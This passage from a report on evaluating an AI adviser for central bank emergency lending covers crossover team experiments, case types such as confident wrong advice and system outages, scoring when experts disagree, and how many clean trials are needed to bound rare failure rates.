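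To measure that, testers need fixed files, prepared replies and a comparison group. They can still make the exercise feel somewhat like practice by promising to publish results only for whole groups and never to use them in anyone's appraisal.

### A test of officials with an AI adviser

Suppose several central banks together provide 40 officials, who form eight teams of five. Testers write two sets of four files about invented banks. Four teams handle the first set with the AI adviser and the second set without it, and the other four teams do the reverse. Four teams therefore decide each file with the adviser and four without it, and no team sees a file twice. At two hours per file, the test takes each team 16 hours, spread over at least two days. The adviser also works through each file alone 20 times, using a fresh session each time, because its answer may vary.

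Each set contains the same four kinds of case.

| Case | What the adviser provides | What a good team does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | A recommendation to lend $5 billion against bonds that the custodian has confirmed | Checks the custodian's list and lends |
| Confident wrong advice | The same recommendation with 95 percent confidence, although a document in the file gives another lender a claim on half the bonds | Finds the claim and lends less |
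| False borrower data | A loan based on the borrower's total for pending withdrawals, which the payment orders contradict | Adds up the orders and changes the size of the loan |
| System failure | Useful advice for 30 minutes, then nothing | Switches to the manual procedure and decides in time |

Teams working without AI receive the same documents, so comparing them with teams in the system failure case shows whether losing an adviser halfway through is worse than never having had one. For the case of confident but wrong advice, testers should if possible use a mistake that the adviser made in a trial run, because an invented mistake may be easier or harder to spot than a real one.

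Testers should report the results for each kind of case separately. The adviser goes wrong or stops working in three of the four kinds, far more often than an authority would accept in practice, so an average over all four would make it look worse than it is. If correct advice raises the share of good decisions by 15 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 30, the adviser helps overall when it is wrong in fewer than one case in three. Testers can estimate how often it is wrong by running it alone on hundreds of other files, which takes little of the officials' time.

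Testing the adviser alone also shows whether the officials add anything. Suppose officials alone decide well in 60 percent of cases, the adviser alone in 75 percent, and officials with the adviser in 70 percent. The officials did better with the adviser but not as well as the adviser alone, like the physicians with GPT-4 in Goh and colleagues' trial. To find out why, testers need to measure how often teams accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice, so each team should record its own view before it sees the recommendation. The result would be a reason to train the officials better, not to remove them, because the law gives them the decision.

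### Learning and realism

Officials get better with practice, and a team that sees the confident wrong advice early may distrust the adviser in every later case. Testers should therefore vary the order of the cases and whether a team starts with or without AI. Everyone should first practise with the adviser on a spare case. The debrief should come after the last case, and teams shouldn't discuss the cases before then. Officials will still become suspicious if most of the advice they see has something wrong with it. Adding ordinary cases would reduce this, but each takes another two hours.

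If an exercise compresses months into a day, a valuation that would take weeks in practice can arrive in minutes, which hides the time that AI might save. A test of speed should therefore run in real time, at least for the work that the adviser is supposed to speed up.

The technology can also make a rehearsal unrealistic. The World Bank runs its exercises on a local network with no internet connection, and some authorities have refused to approve remote versions because they worry about information security. A commercial AI system normally needs an internet connection. If officials rehearse with a small model on a local computer, they will not have practised with the commercial system they would use in a crisis.

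### Scoring a decision when experts disagree

The Northwest African scenario was designed to have no ideal outcome, and the authorities split about evenly on emergency lending. Their local banks and laws differed, so the split doesn't prove that experts would disagree about the same case, though they often might. The testers know whether their invented bank is solvent, but they shouldn't penalise a team for a reasonable loan that turned out badly.

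Testers can instead score each decision by its expected cost, using the rule from the worked example. With a 50 percent chance of solvency and a $4 billion cost of refusing a solvent bank, a team that lends scores $1 billion worse than a team that refuses, whatever later happens to the bank. This scoring is fair only if the testers give every team the same cost figures.

Where the costs are in dispute, five experienced crisis managers could judge the file separately before the test. If at least four agree, testers can treat their answer as correct. If they split three to two, testers should score only the parts they can check, such as whether the team found the other lender's claim, used the latest figures and obtained the consent that the law requires. The people who grade the teams' records shouldn't know which teams had AI. A decision made after the bank's cash has run out should count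 as a refusal, because the bank has already failed by then.

### What 20 clean trials prove

Even a well-designed test produces few results. In the test above, teams would make eight decisions with AI and eight without it on files for which the AI gives confident but wrong advice. Suppose they get six right without AI and only two with it. This would be limited evidence that the advice misled them, because if AI made no difference and the decisions were independent, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 13 percent of the time. If four groups of central banks ran the test and together got 24 of 32 right without AI and 8 of 32 with it, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

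Rare failures are harder to rule out. Suppose an adviser completes 20 independent trials without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of this is (1 − *f*)²⁰. An adviser that fails in 10 percent of crises would still have a 12 percent chance of passing all 20 trials, and one that fails in about 14 percent would have a 5 percent chance. So at 95 percent confidence, 20 trials without a serious failure rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent, or roughly one crisis in seven.

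The adviser needs 59 clean trials to bring that limit down to 5 percent and 299 to bring it down to 1 percent. Lee advises against holding exercises with top decision-makers more than once a year, so 59 exercises would take 59 years. The exercises are also expensive. One in March 2021 involved about 40 senior officials, 70 support staff and 15 organisers, according to slides by Ruth Walters of the Financial Stability Institute.

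The trials also have to be independent. If four teams each work through the same five files and receive the same advice, they produce 20 results but only five separate tests of the advice. Five trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 45 percent. Running the adviser alone on 300 files has the same weakness if the testers produced all 300 by changing the names and numbers in a few originals. The count of trials should restart after a major update, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

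A single exercise can still reveal a fault, such as nobody on the night shift having permission to open the adviser.

### Practising for system failure

Authorities can rehearse losing the adviser without running a full exercise. Walters lists cheaper formats, including walkthroughs of written procedures and narrow tests of templates and tools. Lee thinks authorities can run limited exercises as often as once a quarter, with different participants each time. In one, organisers could switch the adviser off without warning and ask staff to value a pool of loans by hand, find the custodian's telephone number and prepare a loan at the central bank's usual haircut.

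A failure that produces no error message is harder to notice. The adviser might lose its link to the payment system at 9 p.m. and still show the same cash balance two hours later. Organisers can measure how long it takes somebody to notice that the time beside the figure is out of date. Staff should also practise bringing the adviser back into use. If officials lent $5 billion while it was down, its next recommendation may leave out that loan, so somebody has to update its records before anyone reads its advice.

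The organisers should sometimes cut off the borrowers' AI systems too. An outage at a shared supplier could leave several banks unable to produce their figures on the night they ask for loans. The central bank would then have to check more files by hand without its AI adviser.
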